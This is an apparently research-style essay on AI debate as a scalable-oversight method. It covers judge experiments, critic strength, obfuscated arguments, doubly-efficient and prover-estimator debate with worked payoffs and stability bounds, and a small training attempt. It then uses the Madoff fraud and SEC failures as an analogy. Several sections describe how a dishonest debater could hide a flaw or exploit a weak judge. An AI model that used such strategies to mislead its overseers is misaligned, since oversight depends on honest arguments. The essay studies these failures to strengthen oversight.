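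People may be better at using a debate than weak models are. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while one-sided advice produced no improvement. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall was not statistically significant.

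These AI judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had far less room to improve than the humans did. After reading the debate, the humans were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that a weak model standing in for people supervising a more capable AI system may be so bad at following arguments that the test mostly measures this weakness. Hiding information from a capable judge avoids that problem, but then the debaters' only advantage is having read something the judge has not.

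### More rounds or a better critic?

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested whether a more persuasive critic helps get flaws across. It used best-of-N selection to imitate what training would reward, without training any models. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, more than 50,000 texts in all. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

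The researchers could make either side stronger by giving it more options to choose from. The critic picks the critique that lowers the judge's estimate most, and the proponent picks the solution that holds up best. The researchers then checked whether the chosen solution was correct. The main experiment used 28 questions from three sets: programming problems, visual puzzles, and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

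Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge liked best raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, it lowered accuracy even as the judge's approval rose, because the proponent found wrong answers that the judge liked. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

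Strengthening the critic by letting it choose from ten critiques made almost no difference to accuracy. This can happen when an ordinary critique is already enough to make the proponent switch to the right solution. Suppose the judge gives a wrong solution a 90% chance of being correct and a right one 80%, so the proponent submits the wrong one. An ordinary critique of each lowers these to 50% and 70%, and the proponent switches to the right one. The most damaging critiques lower them to 30% and 60%, which leaves the proponent's choice the same.

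Arcadia Alignment does not consider the question settled, because 28 questions are too few to detect a small benefit and the questions may have been too easy to need a better critic. There is also some evidence in the other direction from preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which a fixed critic that did not train alongside the proponent worked no better than no critic. Over many questions, a proponent in training can learn habits that fool a particular critic, which cannot happen when solutions are chosen from a ready-made set.

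The evidence on extra rounds is also mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped when they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, but not with their normal judge. Elasky and colleagues found that all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement and none from later rebuttals. But they measured single verdicts, with no proponent selecting or learning answers that exploit the judge. Extra rounds seem most useful when there is such a proponent.

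Arcadia Alignment also noticed that a critic can find a real flaw and still fail to convince the judge. To save money, the researchers turned off the critic's private reasoning, so it had to search for errors in front of the judge. It often announced several flaws and withdrew each one before finding a real one. By then, the judge had good reason to doubt the critic.

### Errors that neither side can find

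These experiments mostly don't test obfuscated arguments. The maths, code and logic tasks have known answers and solutions short enough for a capable critic to examine in full. There was little need to narrow the dispute over many rounds, which is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' finding that one message from the critic was enough. They say the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their setup.

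The gap that Saunders and colleagues measured comes closer to covering flaws that a critic knows about but cannot demonstrate, because it includes cases in which a model can tell that something is wrong but cannot say what. But it does not distinguish a model that cannot put a flaw into words from one that cannot locate it. Better training in writing critiques could help the first kind of model much more than the second.

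A brief search found no experiment that deliberately got current language models to produce obfuscated arguments. The physics debates between humans remain the main practical evidence for the problem. In the nearest recent work, *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to test prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to deal with obfuscation. They describe their study as the first end-to-end test of the method. It used reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers.

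A direct test could give the debaters one of the thousand-step arguments from the previous section and too little computing time to check every step. Other debates would use sound arguments of the same length, with a critic who falsely claims there is an error somewhere. The researchers could then measure how often the judge tells the flawed arguments from the sound ones.

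## Can debate rules relieve the critic of finding the error?

Under the rules described so far, a critic who knows that an argument is wrong still has to say where. Researchers have tried to make this easier by requiring the proponent to write out every step, so that the critic can search them all. They have also tried dropping the requirement to locate the error. The critic then only has to say how doubtful each subclaim is, and the proponent has to show that the doubt is misplaced.

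### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate. As in the million-step computation in the first section, the proponent writes down every step, the critic names one it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Each step has to be simple enough for a person to judge.

The proof for that computation assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, but in doubly-efficient debate the honest debater doesn't need it. If the full reasoning takes *T* steps, an honest debater can win with roughly *T* log *T* steps of work, even if the dishonest opponent has unlimited computing power. An honest critic can read the record until it reaches the false step.

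The steps can include questions that people disagree about. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One step is to decide whether a study contains a clear methodological flaw. The system states a probability, say 75%, that a human rater would see one. If the critic challenges this figure, human raters answer the question, and the proponent wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

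Small errors in such probabilities can add up over a long argument. The proof therefore assumes a limit, *K*, on how far they spread. If every probability is off by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer is off by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human answers needed grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument, so the method saves effort only when *K* is well below the square root of *T*. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million answers on the disputed step even for *K* = 1. Proofs of this kind rarely aim for small constants, so the practical number could be far lower.

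The length of the record is a more serious problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same research, argues that AI reasoning should always have a version that people could judge step by step. Human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, so under a standard assumption in computer science the human version should be longer only by a polynomial factor. But a polynomial factor can still make the record far too long. If a system reaches a conclusion in 10,000 steps, and each takes 10,000 human-sized steps to justify, the full record has 100 million steps. For a rule of thumb that a model absorbed in training, the record might be as long as the training data.

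The proponent can write less by writing out the system's own 10,000 steps and expanding only the one the critic picks, for a total of 20,000 steps. But the critic then has to know which step to pick, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

The same post describes an attempt to catch a proponent that claims to know things it can't know. The critic makes up a problem that is similar to the disputed subclaim and whose answer it already knows, then gives the problem to a fresh copy of the proponent. An art buyer could likewise test a self-proclaimed expert on forgeries by commissioning a forgery. In the factoring example, the critic would multiply two large primes it chose itself.

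Testing the proponent on a made-up problem with a known solution doesn't work for every kind of problem, because making one up is sometimes as hard as solving one. A reader asked why the proponent couldn't say that it doesn't know the answer to the test problem. The reply was that repeated failures on test problems would count against the proponent only if those problems were about as hard as the original, and that the researchers had found no useful way to show that they were.

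### Asking the critic for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate follows a single short path through the argument, but the critic no longer has to choose the path. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the proponent the prover and the critic the estimator. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability then comes out as yes or no. If it agrees with the prover's answer, the prover gets a small starting payment.
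2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into *q* subclaims that together decide it.
3. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
4. A second random draw, based on these probabilities, marks each subclaim as true or false. The marks either support the claim or don't, and one side pays the other according to the rule below.
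5. The prover picks one subclaim, ideally the one whose probability is furthest from the truth, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the new claim.
6. When a subclaim is simple enough, the judge decides whether it is true. The judge's answer then takes the place of the random draw.

The payment to the prover in each round is

stake × direction × (result − *p*),

where *p* is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and the result is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it doesn't. The direction is +1 if the prover said that *p* was too low, −1 if it said too high, and 0 if it said about right. When the payment is negative, the prover pays the estimator.

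Suppose the estimator assigns a claim a 30% probability of being true, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 80%. A prover who said 30% was too low wins 0.7 of the stake 80% of the time and loses 0.3 the rest of the time, for an average gain of 0.5. The estimator can prevent this gain by keeping its probabilities consistent from one level to the next, but at the bottom level its probabilities have to match the judge's answer.

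### Why hiding the error stops paying

If an argument depends on ten subclaims all being true, but exactly one is false and neither side can tell which, a critic that has to choose will pick the false one a tenth of the time. In this case, the estimator assigns each subclaim a 1 in 10 chance of being false.

The critic also has to say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false. If it treated the ten chances as independent, there would be about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all the subclaims were true. This would contradict its view that the main claim is certainly false, and the prover could profit from the contradiction.

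The prover now has to pick a subclaim and bet on it. It will probably pick a true one, for which the estimator's 90% is too low by only 1/10. If it says "too low" at a stake of 1, it wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" reverses every payment, so the average is zero again.

The prover can split the chosen subclaim into ten more and hide any error among them in the same way. Each of these has a 1 in 100 chance of being false, so the estimator assigns it a 99% probability of being true, which is off by 1/100 if the subclaim is true. The prover wins 0.01 in 99 debates out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. With *q* subclaims in each split, the estimator's probability is usually off by 1/*q* after one round and by at most 1/*q*² after two.

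To profit from these bets, the prover would have to know better than the estimator where the error is. The prover doesn't get the starting reward either, because it answered yes and the estimator gave yes a probability of zero. So the prover gains nothing from an argument whose flaw neither side can find, and the estimator never has to find it.

The judge still has to be able to answer the last question. If that question is about the reading on a meter in the landlord's locked cellar, the judge cannot check it, and there is no basis for setting the rewards in the last round.

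### Stability

A dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities when all ten subclaims are true. An honest prover then wins every bet, but it wins only 0.1 of the stake after one round and 0.01 after two, and with six levels of splits it would win a millionth. A sound argument and an obfuscated one would therefore earn almost the same reward.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest prover to use an argument that many small doubts can't overturn. They measure this with a stability value, ρ. If the estimator's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, its probability for the conclusion must be within ρε of the truth. A low ρ means the argument is robust.

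A conjunction, which is a claim that *q* subclaims are all true, has a stability value of *q* when it is true. The estimator can give each subclaim a probability ε of being false, with no two ever false together, which makes the conjunction false with probability *q*ε. This is the highest possible probability, because the chance that at least one subclaim is false is never more than the sum of their separate chances. With ten subclaims, a 1% chance of error in each can give the conjunction a 10% chance of being false.

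Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with meta-analysis, in which scientists combine many studies and typically drop each one in turn to see how much the conclusion changes. Suppose eight sound studies support a drug, and the conclusion survives losing any one study but fails if any two are lost. If the estimator gives each study a 1% chance of being wrong, those chances add up to 8%. But two studies have to fail together for the conclusion to fail, so the estimator can make it fail at most 4% of the time, which gives a stability value of 4. If any five of the eight studies were enough to support the conclusion, four would have to fail together and the value would be 2.

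The value also depends on how many of the studies are sound. If one of the eight is worthless and the conclusion needs seven sound ones, losing any of the others would overturn it, and the value rises to 7.

For the code review in the first section, stability means that the coder supplies enough tests. The reviewer may doubt that any single test proves much, but together the tests still make it likely that the code works. If the code fails in a way neither side can identify, the reviewer can give low probabilities to the coder's claims, and the coder can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

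This moves much of the work from the critic to the prover. An honest prover can no longer rely on a correct argument that depends on every step holding, even when it knows that every step holds. It has to find an argument for the same conclusion that can tolerate a failed step, and there may not be one.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let *d* be the number of times the prover splits a claim on the way to the judge. The stake is 1 in the last round, 1/ρ in the round before it, 1/ρ² in the round before that, and so on back to the starting payment of 1/ρ^(*d*+1).

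The theorem has two parts. **Completeness** concerns an honest prover that answers correctly, knows the answer to every subclaim in its argument, and uses an argument with a stability value of at most ρ. Whatever the estimator does, and however much computing power it has,

expected payment to the prover ≥ 1/ρ^(*d*+1).

**Soundness** concerns a prover with any strategy, honest or not. For each one there is an estimator of limited size that, averaged over the questions, ensures

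expected payment to the prover ≤ Pr(the prover's answer is right)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η.

Here η is a margin that the estimator can reduce with more computation. If the prover is right on 60% of questions, it can earn at most 60% of the honest reward, plus η. Soundness doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover can't exceed this limit by making a fragile argument, although an honest prover can lose its reward if its argument is fragile.

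The drug example shows why a dishonest estimator can't gain against an honest prover. There is one split, so the starting payment is 1/16, the next stake is 1/4 and the last is 1. The drug works and all eight studies are sound, but the estimator gives the drug only a 60% chance of working. This saves the estimator 40% of the starting payment on average, or 0.025. The honest prover says 60% is too low.

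If the estimator now tells the truth about the studies, the random draw supports the conclusion and the prover wins 1/4 × 0.4 = 0.1. If it instead stays consistent with its 60%, it must be wrong by at least 0.1 about some study, because the stability value is 4 and its estimate for the conclusion is 0.4 too low. The prover picks that study, the judge confirms that it is sound, and the prover wins at least 0.1 at the final stake. Either way, the estimator loses at least 0.1 to save 0.025, and mixing the two strategies doesn't help.

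Soundness is harder to prove. The proof describes a hypothetical builder who constructs the estimator through a series of corrections. Whenever the prover can profit on average by betting that certain probabilities are too low, the builder raises them a little, then looks for the next profitable bet. Each correction brings the estimator closer to the truth, so the number of corrections is limited. The finished estimator applies all of them, querying the prover as it goes.

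Nobody could build an estimator this way, because choosing the corrections requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but finding one is left to training.

The guarantee also covers only average rewards, so individual debates can still reward the wrong side. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the averages to be enough for training if the estimator keeps adapting to the prover. They recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that it is always adapted to the prover's current behavior. If the prover's average reward stays well below the honest reward, the developer knows that something has gone wrong. The prover may be answering incorrectly, or its arguments may be too fragile.

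### The cost of deep and fragile arguments

The honest reward shrinks with every extra level, and it shrinks faster when the argument is fragile. The following figures come from putting eight subclaims per split into the theorem:

| Subclaims needed, if all eight are true | Stability value | Honest reward, 1 level | 3 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any five | 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Any seven | 4 | 1/16 | 1/256 | 1/4,096 |
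| All eight | 8 | 1/64 | 1/4,096 | 1/262,144 |

At five levels, the argument has 8⁵ = 32,768 claims at the bottom. If only one is false, a critic that guesses at each level will reach it once in 32,768 debates on average. If every split needs all eight subclaims, the honest reward is even smaller, so the new rules give no stronger a training signal than guessing. If any five subclaims are enough, the reward is 1/64, which is far easier to learn from.

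The estimator's work grows too. Leaving out a constant factor, the proof gives it a size of

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / η²,

where *n* is the length of the question and each unit of work may include consulting the prover. The margin η has to be small compared with the honest reward, since otherwise it could hide the difference between a prover that is usually right and one that is usually wrong. This means that 1/η² has to grow at least as fast as ρ^(2(*d*+1)). At five levels, that factor is about 17 million for a stability value of 4 and 69 billion for a value of 8. Each further level multiplies it by 16 in the first case and by 64 in the second.

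Splitting a claim into many subclaims at once also takes a lot of computation, because the estimator has to evaluate every combination of true and false. The term 2^(3*q*) is about 17 million for eight subclaims and 281 trillion for sixteen. Splitting into fewer subclaims at a time avoids this but requires more levels to cover the same argument.

These figures are upper limits, and a better estimator might need much less work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether there is a minimum amount of work that no estimator could avoid. But under the current proof, the method suits arguments that are shallow, split into few parts at each step, and supported by more evidence than they need.

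### The error in the first version

The main theorem in the first preprint, from June 2025, relied on a faulty definition of stability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in the July 2026 version. The old definition covered only estimates in which each subclaim's probability stayed within ε of the truth whatever values had already been drawn for the others, so it left out errors that occur together. For the estimates it did cover, the theorem required the conclusion's probability to change by less than ε/2.

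Suppose that five studies are all sound and that any three are enough to support the conclusion. If the estimator gives each study an independent 1% chance of being wrong, three or more fail in only about one in 100,000 draws, and the conclusion's probability hardly changes. But if the estimator instead assigns a 1% chance to all five being wrong together, the conclusion fails 1% of the time, even though the probability for each study is still off by only 1%.

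The old definition didn't count this second estimate because, once the first study has come out wrong, the estimator considers the second certain to be wrong too, which is much more than 1% from the truth. But a dishonest estimator could still use the estimate in a debate.

The corrected definition covers every pattern of errors, as long as the overall probability of each subclaim is within ε of the truth. Since all the subclaims can fail together, an argument's stability value is now at least 1 whenever its conclusion depends on them at all. The new version also makes the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. In the drug example, this growth made the estimator lose the same amount whether it admitted its error early or late.

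### Making fragile arguments sturdier

A prover with a fragile argument could try to add evidence. In the first preprint, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed collecting several independent pieces of evidence for each basic claim and taking a majority vote. If nine sources are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.09% of the time. If all nine copied the same original, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single source.

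The judge can't tell whether the sources are independent by asking about them one at a time, since each answer would look equally good either way. The judge needs other evidence, such as where each source got its information. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how a judge could establish independence in general. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a post by someone who does not work on debate, sets out the problem more formally.

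This affects safety as well as usefulness. The soundness guarantee holds for a fragile argument, but it covers only the claim being debated. After the change, that claim is that most of the evidence supports the conclusion. If the sources share a mistake, the claim can be true while the conclusion is false.

### The first attempt to train it

Guan and Hou trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about one billion parameters, to play the prover and the estimator. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Two stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the judge. Over up to 100 training rounds, the researchers updated the estimator every round to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's answers, and the prover every fifth round to increase its reward.

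Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from that of the original model. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters were just as erratic, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though it was given the passage.

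This is very weak evidence against the theorem, which applies only to a prover that can break a claim into relevant subclaims and answer them all. Guan and Hou likewise say that their results do not refute the method, but they are less consistent about the cause. They describe the failures as structural and not a result of the models' size, yet list size and computing power among the likely reasons for the lack of learning and suggest that more advanced models are needed.

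The experiment also provides little evidence about obfuscated arguments. The researchers kept the debates shallow to save computing power, and they planted no hidden flaws. The estimator learned directly from the judge's verdicts on subclaims, so its training did not depend on the payments meant to keep it honest. In the cases the method is intended for, the judge could not supply verdicts on most subclaims.

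The results bear on whether training can find the good estimator that the proof shows exists. These estimators did not become reliable even though they could learn from the judge's verdicts. Guan and Hou recommend training the estimator on its own until its probabilities are accurate, then letting the two sides adapt to each other, and finally testing deep arguments with hidden flaws. If the prover could still benefit from obfuscation after a capable model went through all these steps, that would be much stronger evidence against the method than the failure of a one-billion-parameter model.

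## Why did regulators not act on the warnings about Madoff?

Better debate rules do not help when the accused keeps the records the judge needs. Bernard Madoff sent clients statements listing share trades he had never made. He was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, received six substantive complaints about Madoff's investment business between June 1992 and December 2008, according to *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009). Kotz was the SEC's inspector general, an official who investigates the agency itself. The SEC carried out two investigations and three examinations related to that business, but none exposed the fraud.

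The most detailed complaint came from Harry Markopolos, who worked at Rampart, a Boston investment firm that traded options. A colleague came across Madoff's results in late 1999, and Rampart asked Markopolos to work out how to copy them. In *Timeline of Harry Markopolos' Investigation of Madoff Investment Scheme*, he says that four hours of work in February 2000 convinced him the results were fraudulent.

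### Why the returns did not fit the strategy

Markopolos set out his reasoning in files that he emailed to the SEC's Boston office on 1 March 2001, which survive as the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001). Madoff claimed to use a "split-strike conversion", which has three parts:

- He buys shares in 30 to 35 large companies that together track the S&P 100, an index of big American firms.
- He sells call options on the index. The buyers pay him a fee, and he gives up any gains above a set level.
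- He buys put options on the index, which pay out if it falls below a set level and so limit his losses.

Suppose the calls take away gains above 3%, the puts cover losses beyond 3%, and the fees cancel out. The client then gains 3% if the market rises 10%, loses 3% if it falls 10%, and loses 2% if it falls 2%. The options limit the client's losses, but the client still loses money when the market falls.

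Madoff's reported results covered 87 months from January 1993. Markopolos compared them with the S&P 500, a broader share index:

| | Madoff | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual return | 15.62% | 19.58% |
| Standard deviation (how much returns vary) | 4.32% | 12.88% |
| Losing months | 3 | 26 |
| Worst month | −1.44% | −14.58% |

Madoff reported only three losing months, and the market fell in 26, so he reported gains in at least 23 of the months when the market fell. In August 1998, when the index fell 14.58%, he reported a gain of 0.30%.

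The correlation between Madoff's returns and the market was only 0.06, where 1 means that the two move in perfect step. The share of the variation in his returns that the market accounted for is the square of the correlation, which is less than half a percent. A basket of large companies' shares should follow the market much more closely, at least between the levels that the options set. Dividends could not explain the profits either, because the S&P 100 paid only 0.94% a year.

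Markopolos could also compare Madoff's claims with a similar product that Rampart had sold for years. That product earned about two-thirds of the market's return with a third of the risk, and it lost money in bad months, though less than the market did. Madoff claimed 80% of the market's return with the same risk.

The options themselves were a further problem. A marketing document said that the calls and the puts each matched the value of the shares. On 2 May 2000, there were 102,745 S&P 100 call contracts outstanding on the Chicago exchange. Each covered 100 times the index, which stood at 776.75, so together they covered

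102,745 × 100 × $776.75 ≈ $8.0 billion.

Markopolos estimated that Madoff was managing between $3 billion and $7 billion. Madoff would therefore have needed between 38% and 88% of all the calls in existence, and other traders would have noticed. The put contracts covered about $9.5 billion, so he would have needed nearly as large a share of those.

This count leaves out options that Madoff might have bought privately from banks. But in April 2004, SEC examiners found internal emails from another investment firm that had looked into this possibility. According to Kotz, someone at the firm explained step by step in one email that the exchanges had too little volume for Madoff's trades, and that it was inconceivable he could have found anyone to trade with privately.

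### What Markopolos could infer and what he could show

Kotz reports that Markopolos gave the SEC versions of his complaint in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The third was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about 30 warning signs. In the House Committee on Financial Services' *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009), Markopolos dates the second version to October 2001 and the third to November 2005. Resubmissions may explain some of the difference, since he sent a revision of the third on 7 November.

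Harry Markopolos had a strong argument that Madoff's advertised strategy could not produce the advertised returns, but he had no trading records. In 2001, his only document about the fund was a one-page description from another fund that invested with Madoff. The rest of his evidence was public market data, the experience of his employer, Rampart, and investors' remarks, which he labelled as hearsay. He told the SEC, "I have no hard evidence of fraud".

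Madoff's clients also had trouble getting independent evidence of his trades. One London fund asked to send in accountants and was told that only Madoff's brother could audit the business, supposedly for secrecy. It invested more than $200 million anyway. Madoff sent trade tickets to clients' banks, but his own brokerage firm produced them, so they were not proof that the trades had taken place.

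This left Markopolos with two main explanations: a Ponzi scheme or front-running, in which a broker illegally trades ahead of its customers. Madoff also ran a large brokerage business, so he could see customers' orders before they went through. If he knew that a customer wanted to buy a lot of shares at $50, he could buy some first at $50.125. If the price then rose, he would profit, and if it fell, he could sell to the customer at $50 and lose only 12.5 cents a share.

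Markopolos calculated that for a typical $46 share, seeing orders 15 minutes ahead was worth about 12 cents. He doubted that front-running, or trading on such advance knowledge, could support steady gains of 1% to 1.5% a month, but he could not rule it out. In 2001, he also allowed that Madoff might be extraordinarily talented or lucky. By November 2005, in a cover note preserved in Lamore, Nee and Markopolos (2005), *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc*, he called a Ponzi scheme likely and gave front-running only a "slight chance".

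Front-running and a Ponzi scheme each justified an investigation, but they called for different evidence. An investigator looking for front-running compares the times of the broker's trades with the times of customers' orders. This assumes that the trades happened, which an investigator looking for a Ponzi scheme has to question. The SEC's examinations in 2004 and 2005, which followed other complaints, concentrated on front-running.

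### What the SEC could have checked

Madoff controlled his own books, but real trades leave records elsewhere. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) keeps central records of who holds American shares. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which supervised brokers, could supply trading data. Banks and the other parties to his supposed trades would also have had records. The experts whom Kotz hired regard checking trades with an independent party as the most critical step in investigating a possible Ponzi scheme. The SEC came close several times:

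| Inquiry | Outside source | What SEC staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | DTC | Got DTC's records from Madoff and did not ask DTC itself |
| 2004 examination, Washington | NASD | Drafted a request for trading data but did not send it, saying that the data would take too long to review |
| 2005 examination, New York | A financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Asked about certain clients' trades, learned that there was no activity in the period, and did not follow up |
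| 2006 investigation | NASD | Asked whether Madoff held options on a certain date, learned that he held none, and took no further steps |
| 2006 investigation | European trading partners | Drafted a letter and decided not to send it |

During the 2006 investigation, Madoff also gave the SEC his account number at DTC. A check with DTC would have shown that he was trading far less than appeared on his clients' statements. Benefits Canada, citing the inspector general's findings, reports that Madoff was convinced investigators were on to him and was "astonished" when they overlooked this evidence.

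The experts later tried a version of this check. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) compares the account statements of the Kingate funds, which had money with Madoff, with the trades his firm officially cleared over a few days in March 2005. The experts concluded that this kind of comparison and further inquiry would probably have exposed the Ponzi scheme, or at least the fictitious trades.

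They made this judgement after Madoff had confessed, when they knew what to look for. But the SEC received the two replies reporting no trades and no options at the time. There could have been an innocent explanation, such as Madoff using a different bank, but the SEC could have tested it by writing to that bank.

Markopolos, the critic, could not demonstrate the fraud alone because he lacked access to the evidence. The SEC, as judge, could have obtained it but did not use its powers to do so. The case resembles the earlier example of the landlord's padded heating bill, if the meter were in a locked cellar but the gas company also had the readings. Unlike in an obfuscated argument, everyone could name the claim to check, namely that the trades had taken place.

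### How examiners treated the contradictions

Kotz found that SEC examiners in 2004 and 2005 caught Madoff in contradictions, then either disregarded them or asked him to explain. They accepted even implausible explanations. They also discovered that his little-known hedge fund business was making much more money than his famous brokerage, but none of them were concerned by this.

The investigators who took up Markopolos's last complaint were similarly forgiving. They caught Madoff lying almost at once but did not pursue the lies, and they turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence. They spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the funds that invested with him had told their own clients enough. In May 2006, one investigator wrote that they were not telling anyone they had found anything improper "(except for his lies to us, of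 course)", according to Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009).

SEC staff were more suspicious of the critic than of Madoff. In emails with colleagues, SEC examiner Peter Lamore dismissed the 2005 complaint as a "fishing expedition" by someone who wanted to make money. He thought the examiners understood Madoff's operations in enough detail to refute most of the allegations. But that understanding depended heavily on what Madoff had told them, because nobody at the SEC had independently verified the trades. Lamore's colleague John Nee agreed that a Ponzi scheme was unlikely but conceded that there was "still a little mystery" about what Madoff did.

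Lamore had some reason to suspect Markopolos's motive, since Markopolos had asked in 2001 for compensation if a reward existed. But by 2005 Markopolos understood that the SEC paid rewards only in insider-trading cases. Skinner (2008) quotes him as writing in his complaint that no reward was due for exposing a Ponzi scheme, the explanation he thought most likely, so he would have gained nothing from being right about it.

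### Why the checks did not happen

Markopolos told Congress that the SEC failed to act because its staff did not understand the financial instruments involved. *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress* quotes him as doubting that more than one of the agency's 3,500 staff knew how a split-strike conversion worked. He argued that a team of lawyers sent to look at such trades would not find a fraud.

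Kotz agreed that inexperience was a large part of the problem, and that the investigators did not see how significant Markopolos's analysis was. But lack of financial skill does not explain everything, because someone who has never heard of a split-strike conversion can still ask DTC whether a firm holds the shares it claims to hold, and can see that a reply of "no activity" needs an explanation.

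Poor organisation was also part of the reason. Kotz found that the 2004 and 2005 examinations started late, were poorly planned and had too narrow a focus. Two SEC offices were running almost identical examinations, and neither knew about the other's until Madoff told one team that the other had already received the information it wanted. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, the examiners had no formal procedures for handling tips, and one team believed that contacting the funds that invested with Madoff might expose it to legal liability.

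In the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Senator Richard Shelby says that supervisors dismissed staff's remaining questions because the next step would take too long or fall outside the examination's scope. Madoff's reputation also protected him. He had chaired the Nasdaq stock exchange and sat on SEC advisory committees, and Kotz told senators that many staff "just didn't believe" he could be running a Ponzi scheme (The Washington Times, 2009).

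The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that financial or personal ties to the Madoff family had influenced the staff's work. In *Written Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, Markopolos (2009) blamed "systemic and structural incompetence" rather than corruption.

The SEC has to choose which complaints to pursue. At the House hearing, Representative Scott Garrett said the agency reported receiving tens of thousands of them. That volume is a reason not to investigate every tip fully, but it is a weaker excuse for failing to finish any of the outside checks in the five inquiries the SEC did open, since those checks would have taken much less work than the rest of the inquiries.

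Kotz found that several private firms, which had no power to demand records, looked at the same warning signs as the SEC and decided that investing with Madoff was unwise. Their task was easier in one respect, because an investor can decline to invest on suspicion alone, while a regulator needs evidence to shut a business down. But the SEC could have used the same suspicion as a reason to collect that evidence.

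The unfinished inquiries also helped Madoff. When potential investors hesitated, he told them that the SEC had examined his operations, and they were reassured that it had not found fraud. Markopolos told the House Committee on Financial Services that the scheme had grown from between $3 billion and $7 billion in 2000 to $30 billion in 2005 and $50 billion by the end. These figures include profits that Madoff invented. In late 2009, the trustee winding up his firm put investors' losses at at least $21.2 billion, Insurance Journal reported.

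The ABA Journal reported that in December 2008, as withdrawals exceeded his cash, Madoff confessed to his sons, who worked at his firm. On 11 December, the SEC charged him with fraud and federal prosecutors brought criminal charges. He pleaded guilty the following March and was sentenced to 150 years in prison.

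## Why do some frauds become provable only when they collapse?

Madoff's false account statements satisfied his clients as long as they left their money with him. A client who does not need the money has little reason to find out whether it is there. Once clients ask for it back, the fraudster has to pay them in cash, and forged paperwork no longer helps.

### A fund that pays every withdrawal for sixteen years

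Suppose a manager takes £100 million from clients, leaves it in a bank account that pays no interest, and tells the clients that it is earning 10% a year. Each year, clients withdraw 10% of their reported balance and new clients deposit £15 million. The withdrawals cancel out the invented gains, so the reported balance grows by £15 million a year. In millions of pounds:

| Year | Deposits | Withdrawals | Reported balance at year end | Actual cash at year end |
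|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 115 | 105 |
| 4 | 15 | 14.5 | 160 | 111 |
| 8 | 15 | 20.5 | 220 | 98 |
| 12 | 15 | 26.5 | 280 | 61 |
| 16 | 15 | 32.5 | 340 | 0 |

For the first four years, the cash grows. After eight years, the manager has £98 million and owes £220 million, but has paid every withdrawal in full and on time. A cautious client who tests the fund by withdrawing a small sum will trust it more. If nothing changes, the scheme fails in year 17, when clients ask for £34 million and only £15 million comes in.

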